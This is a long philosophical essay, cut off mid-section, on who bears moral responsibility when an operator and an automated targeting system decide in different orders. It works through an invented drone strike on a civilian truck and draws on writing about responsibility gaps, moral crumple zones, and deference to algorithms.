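# Moral responsibility when humans and machines decide in different orders

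## The possible orders of decision, and what responsibility requires

When a person and an automated system both contribute to a decision, one of them usually decides first. In a machine-first sequence, the machine proposes or decides, and a human then approves, stops or reverses the result, as when a radiologist confirms or dismisses a shadow that software has marked on a scan. In a human-first sequence, a human decides, and a machine then blocks, changes or carries out the decision, as when a car's software brakes for an obstacle after the driver has set a speed.

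Either sequence can end in harm, and the order seems to affect who is responsible. Someone who approves a machine's mistake has done something different from someone whose sound decision a machine spoiled, even if the damage is the same. The question of responsibility is most pressing in the use of military force, where the harm may be a killing and the rules of war assume that somebody is accountable for it.

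### One strike, five arrangements

In an invented case, an operator sits at a console in a command post while a targeting system, software joined to drone cameras and a missile launcher, watches a stretch of road. A covered truck appears whose shape and heat match those of the trucks the enemy uses to move rockets. A missile destroys it. The people inside turn out to have been civilians leaving their village. The commander could have divided the work between operator and system in any of five ways.

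Under approval, the system marks the truck as a rocket carrier and proposes a strike, which goes ahead only if the operator approves it. The operator looks at the screen and approves the strike.

Under a veto, the system marks the truck and starts a twenty-second countdown. The missile will launch unless the operator stops it, and the operator does not.

A machine block is also a veto, but the machine holds it. The operator decides the truck is a rocket carrier and orders the strike. The system checks the order against its own data and can refuse to fire if it detects signs of civilians. It detects none and fires.

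Under alteration, the operator orders a strike on another truck, half a kilometre ahead, which really is carrying rockets. The system rates the covered truck as the better match and sends the missile to that truck instead.

Under an advance order, the operator instructs the system at dawn to strike any truck with a certain shape and heat signature that enters this stretch of road before dusk. Hours later the covered truck drives in. By then the operator cannot call the missile back.

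An override is any act by the second party that stops or reverses the first party's decision. The operator can override the system under approval and under the veto, and the system can override the operator under the machine block. Under alteration, the system goes further and replaces the operator's choice with a different one.

All this treats a decision as a single event, which is a simplification. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), by the US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung, divides a decision into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and putting a value on each result. They would give machines most of the work in the first three steps and leave the valuing to people, who can do it long beforehand. In their example, a commander gives the destruction of an enemy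 aircraft carrier 1,000 points and the loss of a fighter jet minus 500. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two while losing two jets. If a system proposes a strike based on such values, the decision looks machine-first to the operator who receives the proposal and human-first to the commander who set the values. DeWees and colleagues conclude that ethical responsibility lies with whoever set the trade-offs. That is plausible where the values were bad, but less convincing for the covered truck, where the values may have been decent and the mistake was in the estimate of what the truck was carrying.

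### In, on and off the loop

Military writers usually sort these arrangements by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a decision gets made. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 1965 review for NASA that already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. He also quotes the 2012 definitions from the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, on the loop if it can do both under the oversight of someone able to override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, uses the slightly narrower term "off the loop" for systems that no human can guide or override once they are deployed.

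| Arrangement | Decides first | Can act last | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | System | Operator | In |
| Veto | System | Operator | On |
| Machine block | Operator | System | In, since the missile needs a human command |
| Alteration | Operator | System | Unclear: a human gave a command, but for another target |
| Advance order | Operator | System | Off, unless the loop takes in the order at dawn |

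"In the loop" thus covers both approval, where the operator decides last, and the machine block, where the operator decides first. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". In that usage, being in the loop means acting first. The doctrine looks ahead to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which does not settle whether the human starts the process or signs off at the end.

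The label also depends on where one draws the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that works out its own course to an aircraft. The pilot is out of the loop if it contains only that calculation, but in it if it contains the decision to release the missile. DiNapoli finds the same problem with uncrewed "wingman" aircraft that take broad instructions from a pilot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in a book on AI and national security, counts a human as always in it, because some human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. One could disagree in the same way about the order at dawn. The Dutch government has taken a view close to Baker's, placing human control with commanders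 at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise this "wider loop" as overly permissive.

Even when people agree on a label, they can still disagree about how good the human's part in the decision is. C-RAM, a US Army gun system, detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, then engages them after a human operator certifies the target, which formally counts as human approval. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, with barely enough time for a person to react.

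The main US rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not use the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the directive's 2023 revision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) was still correcting officials who believed that the directive required one. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a human. Weapons that an operator supervises also count, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The veto and the advance order therefore fall into the same class, though only the veto lets the operator stop the missile. The 2012 version came closer to regulating the order of decisions itself.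 If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, that version barred it from engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

### What "responsible" can mean

Everyone in the truck case, including the people who built the drone, helped cause what happened. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) rightly sets this merely causal responsibility aside, since a rockfall can also cause a death without being morally responsible for it. Questions about responsibility can concern at least four other things.

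Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome, which differs from being blamed for it. An inquiry can clear a culpable commander and blame an innocent operator. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in placing a stage she calls attributability before blameworthiness. A harm is attributable to people when their connection to it gives others a basis for appraising them morally, even if the appraisal finds that they acted well.

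A person is answerable for what happened if others can properly ask her to explain and justify it. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gives a similar definition as one meaning of responsibility, that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. His other meaning, taken from P. F. Strawson, is that the person is a fitting target for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. Someone can be responsible in the first sense but not the second. An operator who approved the strike after carefully examining a misleading picture may deserve no resentment and still owe the families an account. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death in war and the reasons for it.

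Legal liability is what a court can impose, and its rules need not match what people deserve. Matthias mostly treats law and morality together, but one of his examples separates them. A self-adjusting lift strands an executive for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. Matthias thinks German law may make nobody liable for the loss, but one can still ask who was morally responsible for it.

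The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. An operator can neglect that duty without harming anyone, and can still kill the wrong people after fulfilling it completely. Whether a lapse also makes the operator blameworthy for a particular strike depends mainly on control and knowledge.

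### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Porter adds that the person must be the kind of agent who can bear responsibility and must have helped cause the harm. Matthias, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires that the agent know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to form a decision freely, and be able to choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. In his view, if the vehicle drops into a hole, neither the technician nor anybody else is responsible for the loss.

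A person can control a machine without operating it at the moment it does harm. Fischer and Ravizza say that an agent has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Wood illustrates this with an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. The owner comes to work in a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood argues that the owner controlled the thermostat all along and is at fault for forgetting the colleague. Setting limits in advance on where and how a weapon operates can give a soldier the same kind of control, so that a strike nobody is watching is still the soldier's own act. The comparison is strongest when the person giving the order could foresee the kind of mistake that followed. Whether the order at dawn gave the operator control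 over these deaths depends a good deal on how often trucks of that shape carry villagers.

Conversely, people can have an override within reach but no real control. In one of Porter's cases, a self-driving car prompts its passenger to take over as a small child runs into the road, but gives her less time than she needs. The twenty-second countdown in the truck example could be ample or useless, depending on what the operator has to check. Arguments about whether someone deserves blame for a missed override start from whether they had enough time to use it.

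The knowledge condition does not require certainty. Ignorance is an excuse when it is reasonable, but usually not when the operator could have corrected it by glancing at the screen. An operator who had a clear picture of people climbing into the back of the truck and never looked at it has a weak excuse.

### Why few writers blame the machine

Wood denies that present systems, or those likely in the near future, are agents, which is a reason not to blame the targeting system. On this view, such systems execute processes, and speaking of their "decisions" is loose talk. A machine that "decides" to strike the truck has only produced an output that settles what happens unless someone intervenes.

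Sparrow bases his argument on punishment. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. He assumes that punishment must make its object suffer, and that this suffering would leave us feeling we had done a serious wrong if the accused proved innocent. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine it suffering. A machine that did meet the test would be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a soldier would still put a moral person at risk. Readers who doubt that punishment requires suffering can reject this argument, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues against Sparrow's view. Wood's point about agency does not depend on Sparrow's argument. Porter agrees that today's systems are not morally responsible, but she thinks a future machine that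 learns genuine regard for others is both conceivable and physically possible, and she would give such a machine a small share of the responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

If the machine cannot bear the blame, some human should. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions. Matthias, who named the problem, argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine, because it gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for machines that learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make errors to improve. In genetic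 programming, simulated evolution produces the software, so the programmer does not even write the program. With each of these techniques, the maker loses more control and the operator does not gain it, until nobody has enough to be justly responsible. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines.

Matthias raises two objections to the obvious remedy of having an expert check every output. Discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer, he argues that it exists for places without an expert, and that nobody would need such machines if each came with a supervisor. This objection applies better to a remote clinic than to a command post, which does have an operator. His second objection is that supervision is impossible where the machine has information that the human lacks, or works too fast for a human to control. Either could be true at the command post.

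Sparrow bases his version on autonomy. In his example, an airborne weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for reasons of its own, with no malfunction and no confusion in its orders. Sparrow argues against blaming the programmers, who may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly. The weapon is autonomous because it can make choices they did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that they should also answer for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But when a weapon chooses its own targets, he thinks it unfair to blame the officer for a choice the officer did not control. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be responsible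 themselves. He argues that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so using these weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument could fail in a case where Matthias's succeeds. Sparrow's applies only to machines that are more than tools but less than moral agents. He says that existing weapons still resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a machine is only a tool, any responsibility stays with whoever put it to work. If Wood is right that current systems are not agents, Sparrow's argument does not establish a responsibility gap in the case of the truck. Matthias's still might, since it requires only that the machine's makers and users cannot predict its behaviour. Porter answers both arguments by denying that responsibility requires control and knowledge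 just before the harm. She traces responsibility back to the people who delegated the task, from those who designed and approved the system to those who used it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. Responsibility on her account therefore depends heavily on earlier choices, including the commander's choice of arrangement.

The responsibility gap arises most naturally when a machine acts last and alone, as under the advance order. Sparrow grants that requiring human approval solves the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that armies will keep this requirement, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio link between weapon and overseer. He also thinks that a version of the problem remains even when humans make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire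 by looking at a display of icons computed by an AI system, which mark each object as friend or foe and predict its path. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear that we can hold the pilot responsible.

### Last move, power and knowledge

That pilot decides last and has full power to hold fire, but has poor knowledge. The order of decision, power and knowledge are separate matters, though a change of arrangement often changes all three at once.

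The order of decision determines who moves last, but not what the last move can do. If a strike needs the operator's approval, the operator's silence saves the truck, but if the operator has only a veto, silence lets the truck be destroyed. A machine that blocks the operator's decision can only prevent a strike, while one that alters it can cause a strike that no human ordered. What the last move can do also depends on time, and Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, doubts that someone merely on the loop will be able to pause, question and stop an active system.

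Knowledge can vary even when sequence and power stay the same. The operator at the console may see the drone's live video or only a red box with the words "rocket carrier", and only the video gives any chance of noticing passengers. Knowledge can also become outdated, because the advance order relied on what the operator had learned by dawn, and the villagers may have decided to leave at noon.

Suppose the operator seems less blameworthy under the advance order than under approval. Under the advance order, the operator decided first instead of last, could no longer stop the missile, and never saw the truck, so any of these three could explain the difference in blame. Comparing approval with the machine block better isolates the effect of order. In both, the missile flies only if the operator and the system each favour the strike, so either can prevent it, and the operator can have the same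 video. Changing the order still changes what the operator knows, because an operator who decides second already knows what the system recommended.

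## When the machine decides first: approving, or failing to stop it

Whether the operator in the truck case must approve or can only veto, they sit at the same console, see the same picture and decide after the same machine. But approving is an act, while not using a veto is an omission. Philosophers disagree about whether people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. The answer affects how much changes morally when an army replaces approval with a timed veto.

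### Approving a strike and letting one happen

The two arrangements differ most when the operator is unsure what the truck is carrying. An operator who must approve the strike can hold it off by waiting, while one who can only veto it has to act on that doubt before the countdown ends. If a frozen screen or a ringing phone keeps the operator from vetoing in time, the strike goes ahead just as if the operator had decided to allow it.

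Carelessly approving a machine's decision is harder to excuse than carelessly failing to stop it. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) calls an action reckless if the person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person never considers the probable harm. Someone who approves a strike while doubting the target is reckless, whereas someone who lets a countdown run out while reading another message is more likely to be negligent.

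The difference shrinks when the operator knows the strike is a mistake. Suppose the operator has watched villagers climb into the truck and lets the countdown finish. This is still an omission, but one movement of a finger would have saved them, and stopping mistaken strikes was the operator's job. This operator seems to deserve nearly as much blame as one who approved the same strike with the same knowledge. An investigator may still find silence harder to interpret than a logged approval, which at least shows that somebody pressed a button. The operator may have stayed silent because they agreed, were distracted or had fainted.

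It is also disputed whether the silent operator caused the deaths at all. In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Kiener uses "joint causation" for cases where several conditions are each necessary for an outcome but sufficient only together. Approval fits this description, since a launch requires both the system's proposal and the operator's consent. An unused veto fits it only on some theories of causation. On a "productive" theory, causing something means transferring energy, and an operator who sits still transfers none. On a counterfactual theory, a cause has to make a difference, so the silence helped cause the deaths if pressing the button would have prevented them. Kiener discusses both theories but sets omissions aside. The counterfactual theory fits ordinary judgement better, since most people would say that a parent who stops feeding a baby causes its death.

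### What makes a failure to act blameworthy

A person is to blame for failing to act only if they had a duty to act, were really able to do so, and either knew what was at stake or were at fault for not knowing. It is not enough that acting would have made a difference, because that is true of many people who fail to stop any given missile. A cook in the command post could have pulled out a cable, but nobody blames the cook, whose job did not include stopping strikes.

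The last two are the usual conditions of control and knowledge. Devitt sets much the same conditions for blame in general, and she does not excuse people who lacked information because they kept themselves from getting it.

The results of these tests depend on what the operator could have checked. Suppose the live video shows only the truck's canvas cover, but a recording from 15 minutes earlier shows people climbing into the back. The operator would need two minutes to find that part of the recording, or ten to reach a patrol that can see the road.

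The operator has a duty to look for signs of a mistake and stop the strike if there are any, whether the countdown lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A careful look at the live picture is all this duty can require in 20 seconds, but it is far from enough in 20 minutes, when the operator also has time to search the recording and call the patrol.

Ability is less straightforward. Pressing the stop button takes a second, so in a narrow sense the operator can stop the missile in either case. If a fault has disconnected the button, the operator cannot stop the missile, however long the countdown. An operator who sees the villagers, decides not to press the button and never learns of the fault deserves blame for not trying, but not for failing to save them. With a short countdown, the button works, but the operator cannot tell in time which strikes need stopping. The same can happen with long countdowns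 if enough of them run at once. With forty 20-minute countdowns, the operator has an average of 30 seconds for each.

The time available affects the knowledge test most. If the operator has only 20 seconds, they have a good excuse for not knowing that there are people under the canvas, because they had no way to find out. If they have 20 minutes, not knowing is still an excuse if they tried to open the recording and found the file corrupt, but not if they never tried.

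One could object that even an operator with 20 seconds can stop every strike they have no time to check. This would turn the veto back into approval, since only strikes that somebody had checked would go ahead. The policy makes good sense for missiles aimed at trucks on a public road, and an operator free to adopt it has a weaker excuse. It makes less sense for guns that shoot down incoming rockets, because stopping them whenever in doubt would leave the people below undefended. The operator also may not be free to adopt it. A commander who chose a 20-second countdown probably wanted faster strikes and may replace an operator who stops most of them.

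### The moral crumple zone

If the countdown is too short for any check and the screen shows only "rocket carrier", the operator's presence makes almost no difference to which strikes happen. An operator who was not free to stop every unchecked strike deserves little blame for a wrong one, but may still get a lot of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

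One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps had started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and turned them off. More than a third of the core melted. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe.

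Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

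The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is closer to a case of an unused veto. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she wheeled a bicycle across the road, while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Devitt, the software identified the bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then changed its classification. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the driver grabbed the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The alert came too late for her to prevent the crash, but she had been looking at her phone and could have seen Herzberg without an alert if she had been watching the road. Only the driver faced criminal charges. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before and made the safety system less sensitive because its alerts distracted the drivers.

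Devitt calls this driver "cooked". Her classification starts from Neta Crawford's argument that militaries tend to blame individuals for civilian deaths that often result from rules, training and procedures. It distinguishes bad apples, who kill civilians deliberately; mad apples, who have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war; and cooked apples, good people whose organisation has put them in a position where they cannot reasonably be expected to decide well. Cooked apples may be blamed unfairly by others, or blame themselves and suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by what one did in war.

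"Cooked" covers people in quite different moral positions. The operator with 20 seconds and a label lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires, and so has a full excuse. The Uber driver had a duty to watch the road, could have braked, and did not know of the danger because she was looking elsewhere. By Devitt's own conditions, she was not blameless. People are known to lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails, and Uber could have planned for that. This is a reason to blame the driver less and Uber more, but unlike the operator, she does not have a full excuse.

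### Accepting the job and answering for the result

Some would say that an operator who accepts a post at a console also accepts responsibility for what happens there. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* cites Jeff McMahan's observation that being a soldier is morally as well as physically risky. Soldiers know they may end up to blame for a wrongful killing, and so do operators. This explains where the duty comes from, but agreeing to stop mistaken strikes does not give anybody the ability to recognise them.

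The operator can still be blameworthy for an earlier choice, such as accepting the job. An operator who has worked at the console for a month knows that 20 seconds is not enough. If the operator could have reported this to the commander and did not, they may deserve blame for that, even if they don't deserve it for staying silent during each countdown. Blame also depends on what the operator knew when taking the job and whether they could realistically have refused it. An operator who accepted a job with 20-minute reviews did not agree to the 20-second reviews the commander later imposed.

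Kiener argues that people can owe an answer for a harm even when they deserve no blame for it. In his account, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He takes an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

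Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what a reason required, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver cannot bring the child back, but he can face the family, and he would wrong them again if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says the argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so on his view the lorry driver is not answerable for the death.

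If Kiener is right, a careful operator who approved the strike on a misleading picture owes an answer for the same reason the driver does. The operator who let a 20-second countdown run out is probably in the same position, provided that omissions can be causes, because pressing the button would have stopped the missile and guarding against mistaken strikes was the operator's job. The operator with the disconnected button is not answerable for the deaths, because nothing that operator did or failed to do affected them. Kiener does not apply his view to these operators himself. He describes a man called Dan, who is supposed to monitor a self-driving car and step in if necessary, but Dan is answerable because settings he chose helped cause the crash.

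Critics may reply that a gap remains when nobody deserves blame, even if someone answers for the harm. Kiener responds that they need to explain why we should want blame once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. An inquiry that starts by asking for answers can still discover fault. Kiener's response seems right about much of what bereaved families want, which is to hear from someone involved why the death happened. It is less convincing about deterrence, since an organisation that expects only to explain itself may do little to avoid the next mistake.

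Several people can owe such an answer for the same strike. Kiener adopts Michael Zimmerman's distinction between full and sole responsibility, on which a person's share does not shrink as more people become responsible. Schieman makes a similar point about blame, using the case of Steven Green, a US soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family. Before the crime, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. His leaders were to blame for keeping him on duty, but this did not lessen his own guilt. Likewise, a commander who sets a countdown too short for any check can be fully to blame for the villagers' deaths, whether or not the operator was paying attention.

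But if so many people share responsibility, there may be too many to hold to account. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility, as opposed to a gap. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may all have contributed to an accident. Holding all of them to account is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. The moral crumple zone looks like a common way of getting this wrong, in which everyone blames the person closest to the controls. Kiener suggests that people can instead volunteer to take responsibility. They thereby permit others to hold them answerable, so singling them out is no longer unjust. The commander who chose the countdown would be a better volunteer than the operator who had to work with it.

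### When the machine is usually right

So far the operator has lacked time or information. It is harder to say what the operator should do with plenty of both when the machine still has the better record. Suppose that one truck in ten on this road carries rockets. The system marks 90% of the trucks with rockets and mistakenly marks 5% of the trucks without them. Out of 1,000 trucks, it gets 945 right, while the operator, working alone, gets 850 right. If the operator always replaced the system's judgement with their own, the number of mistakes would rise from 55 to 150.

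*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) discusses people who have to rely on a system because they cannot easily check its output. Many philosophers think you should act only on what you know. You cannot know something false, so anyone who acts on a wrong output breaks this rule, but they do not always deserve blame. If you go to the fridge for the milk you bought yesterday and somebody has stolen it, you acted on a false belief but don't deserve blame.

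Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take a similar view of recruiters who rely on software that scores recorded job interviews. A recruiter could watch the recording but usually has no time, and so deserves less blame for following a wrong score. They judge the crew of the USS *Vincennes* more harshly. The crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people, although the ship had a log of commercial flights and data showing that the plane was climbing rather than diving to attack.

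Deferring to the system is therefore blameless if the operator has good grounds to trust it in this kind of case and has looked for contrary evidence within reach. A good overall record is not enough. Of the 1,000 trucks, the system marks 135 for destruction, and 45 of those, a third, carry no rockets. It is still right about nearly 95% of all trucks, because most of them are harmless and correctly left unmarked. An operator who approves every proposal because "the system is 95% accurate" has misunderstood the figure, and anyone who trained the operator to think this way shares the blame.

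Counting mistakes also gives them all the same weight, even though letting a rocket truck pass and killing a family are different mistakes. An operator who is worse than the system overall may still be better at noticing passengers. Such an operator should defer to the system about vehicles but be slower to defer about people.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave open how much blame someone deserves for overruling a machine that turns out to be right, though they note that people often follow algorithms less than they should. To be consistent, we should probably judge overruling a machine by the same standard as deferring to it, which is whether the person had good reasons at the time. In 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment reported five incoming American missiles with the highest level of certainty. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had about 25 minutes before they could strike. After five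 minutes, he decided to report a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. The equipment had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. His reasons would have been just as good if the missiles had been real, even though his decision would have been a terrible mistake.

The operators at Three Mile Island also overruled a machine's correct decision when they turned off the backup pumps. They too had a reason, because their instruments seemed to show too much water. Given what they could know, they deserve less blame than the newspapers gave them, and the people responsible for the instruments deserve more.

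An operator who overrules a more accurate system on a hunch has a weaker defence. If the truck gets away and its rockets hit a town, the operator will have risked other people's lives without being able to say why. Experienced people sometimes notice things they cannot name, so a hunch may be some evidence if that operator's hunches have usually been right. A commander can often order a cancelled strike again, but nobody can reverse a completed one, so the operator should need less evidence to stop a strike than to approve it, even when the system is more accurate.

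### Giving operators reasons to doubt

Devitt points out that when a system disagrees with an expert's intuition, the expert must either follow the system without knowing why or reject its output and risk a worse result. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose making this choice better informed by designing systems to look for "defeaters" and show them to the user. A defeater is information that weakens the case for believing an output. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false, such as a patrol's report of children in the back of the truck. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case, such as a warning that heat haze is distorting its camera image.

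They borrow formal definitions from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. If H is the claim that the truck carries rockets, E is the system's mark and K is background knowledge, one measure of how strongly E supports H is

log [ p(E | H and K) / p(E | not-H and K) ].

An undercutting defeater is information that lowers this number when added to K. In the example, the system marks 90% of rocket trucks and 5% of the others, so the ratio inside the brackets is 18. Suppose that in heat haze it still marks 90% of rocket trucks but also 60% of the others. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the chance that a marked truck carries rockets drops from two in three to one in seven. An operator who sees the haze warning and approves the strike anyway loses the excuse of relying on a good system, even though the warning is not evidence about what this truck carries.

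Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend working out which warnings a system needs by using an established engineering method, listing in advance the ways a product can fail. A system may simply be imperfect, or the world may have changed since its training. It may lack relevant information, be biased or have learned a meaningless correlation. Devitt describes a model for predicting serious covid that learned such a correlation, judging patients partly by whether they were lying down in their scans. In the truck case, the system might warn that the vehicle looks unlike anything in its training data.

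Some of the most useful warnings would be about civilians. Devitt cites a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which identified ways AI could help prevent them. Software could alert operators to civilians who have moved into the area, or to changes since the last estimate of who would be harmed. It could also warn them that a vehicle full of civilians has taken the place of the intended target, and any of these warnings might have saved the villagers.

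The *Vincennes* had defeaters on board, but they did not help. The room was dark, the ship's sharp turns threw the flight log about, and the screen showing the plane's climb was on the other side of the room. A warning has to reach the person deciding in a form they can use in the time they have, so one that takes two minutes to understand is useless during a 20-second countdown.

Warnings of this kind are part of design for contestability, which means building systems so that people can challenge their decisions. In civilian uses, the person affected can often challenge the decision themselves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss software that estimates how easily a job seeker will find work. If it counts only school qualifications, someone who has learned to code should be able to add that skill. But the people in the truck do not know that a system has marked them and cannot appeal afterwards,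 so nobody will contest the decision on their behalf if the operator does not.

Devitt notes that explanations can add to a user's workload without improving decisions, and that people accept information more readily when it is easy to take in, regardless of the system's limits. She worries particularly about language models, which can give fluent but incomplete arguments for a strike. She therefore suggests interviewing operators, ideally before deployment, about when they felt informed, capable and free to apply their own judgement. Their answers could reveal that an override is unusable in practice, although operators can feel responsible when they are not, and vice versa.

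A good warning gives the operator a better chance to prevent a wrongful strike and less excuse for allowing one. If the commander adds warnings without adding time to read them, the operator has less excuse but no better chance to prevent the strike. The log will record that the system displayed "possible civilians" for 20 seconds and that the operator did nothing, and this is the kind of evidence that puts someone in a moral crumple zone.

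## When the human decides first: blocked, altered or completed by a machine

When the operator gives an order and the system then acts on it, the outcome can differ from what the operator decided. The system may block a strike that the operator should never have ordered, or act on a sound order in a way that causes a disaster. The operator can then be responsible for attempting something, or for taking a risk, without being responsible for the outcome.

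### A wrongful order that the machine blocks

Suppose the operator has watched villagers climb into the covered truck and orders a strike on it anyway. The system detects people under the canvas and does not fire. The villagers drive on and never learn that a strike was ordered.

If a machine blocks an operator's attempt to kill people, there are no deaths to be responsible for, but the operator is responsible for having done everything needed on their part to kill them. The law usually treats this as a lesser wrong than killing. The legal scholar Antony Honoré writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that all legal systems count causing a death as a more serious offence than attempting to cause one.

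It is less clear that the operator deserves less blame. A colleague in another command post might see the same picture and give the same order for the same reasons, but the heat sensor there has failed, and the missile kills a family. In the 1970s, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, in which our judgement of people seems to depend on something they did not control. Michael Zimmerman argues that luck affects what people are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. That seems right here. Only the colleague is responsible for deaths, but a commander has equally good reason to remove either of them from the console.

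What the operator attempted depends on what they meant to bring about. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter from a book on criminal law, separates the effects that someone acts to bring about from side-effects they only foresee. An operator who wants the villagers dead has attempted to kill them. An operator who wants to destroy rockets has attempted to destroy rockets, whether they expect villagers to die as well or never looked to see who was in the truck. Each may still have taken an unjustified risk with the villagers' lives, and if so, they are responsible for taking it whether or not the missile flies.

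The risk an operator takes in ordering a strike depends partly on the block. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 strikes a careful operator orders are wrongful, and that the system blocks nine out of ten wrongful orders. Two wrongful strikes then go ahead. If the operator starts relying on the block and stops checking, they might give 300 wrongful orders in every 1,000, and 30 would go ahead, compared with 20 for a careful operator with no block. "The machine should have caught it" is therefore a poor excuse for an operator who stopped checking because they relied on the machine.

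### A justified order that the machine blocks

Now suppose the covered truck is carrying rockets and no civilians. The operator has searched the recording, called the patrol and ordered the strike, but the system misclassifies warm equipment as passengers and blocks the strike. An hour later, the truck's crew fires the rockets at a base and kills four soldiers.

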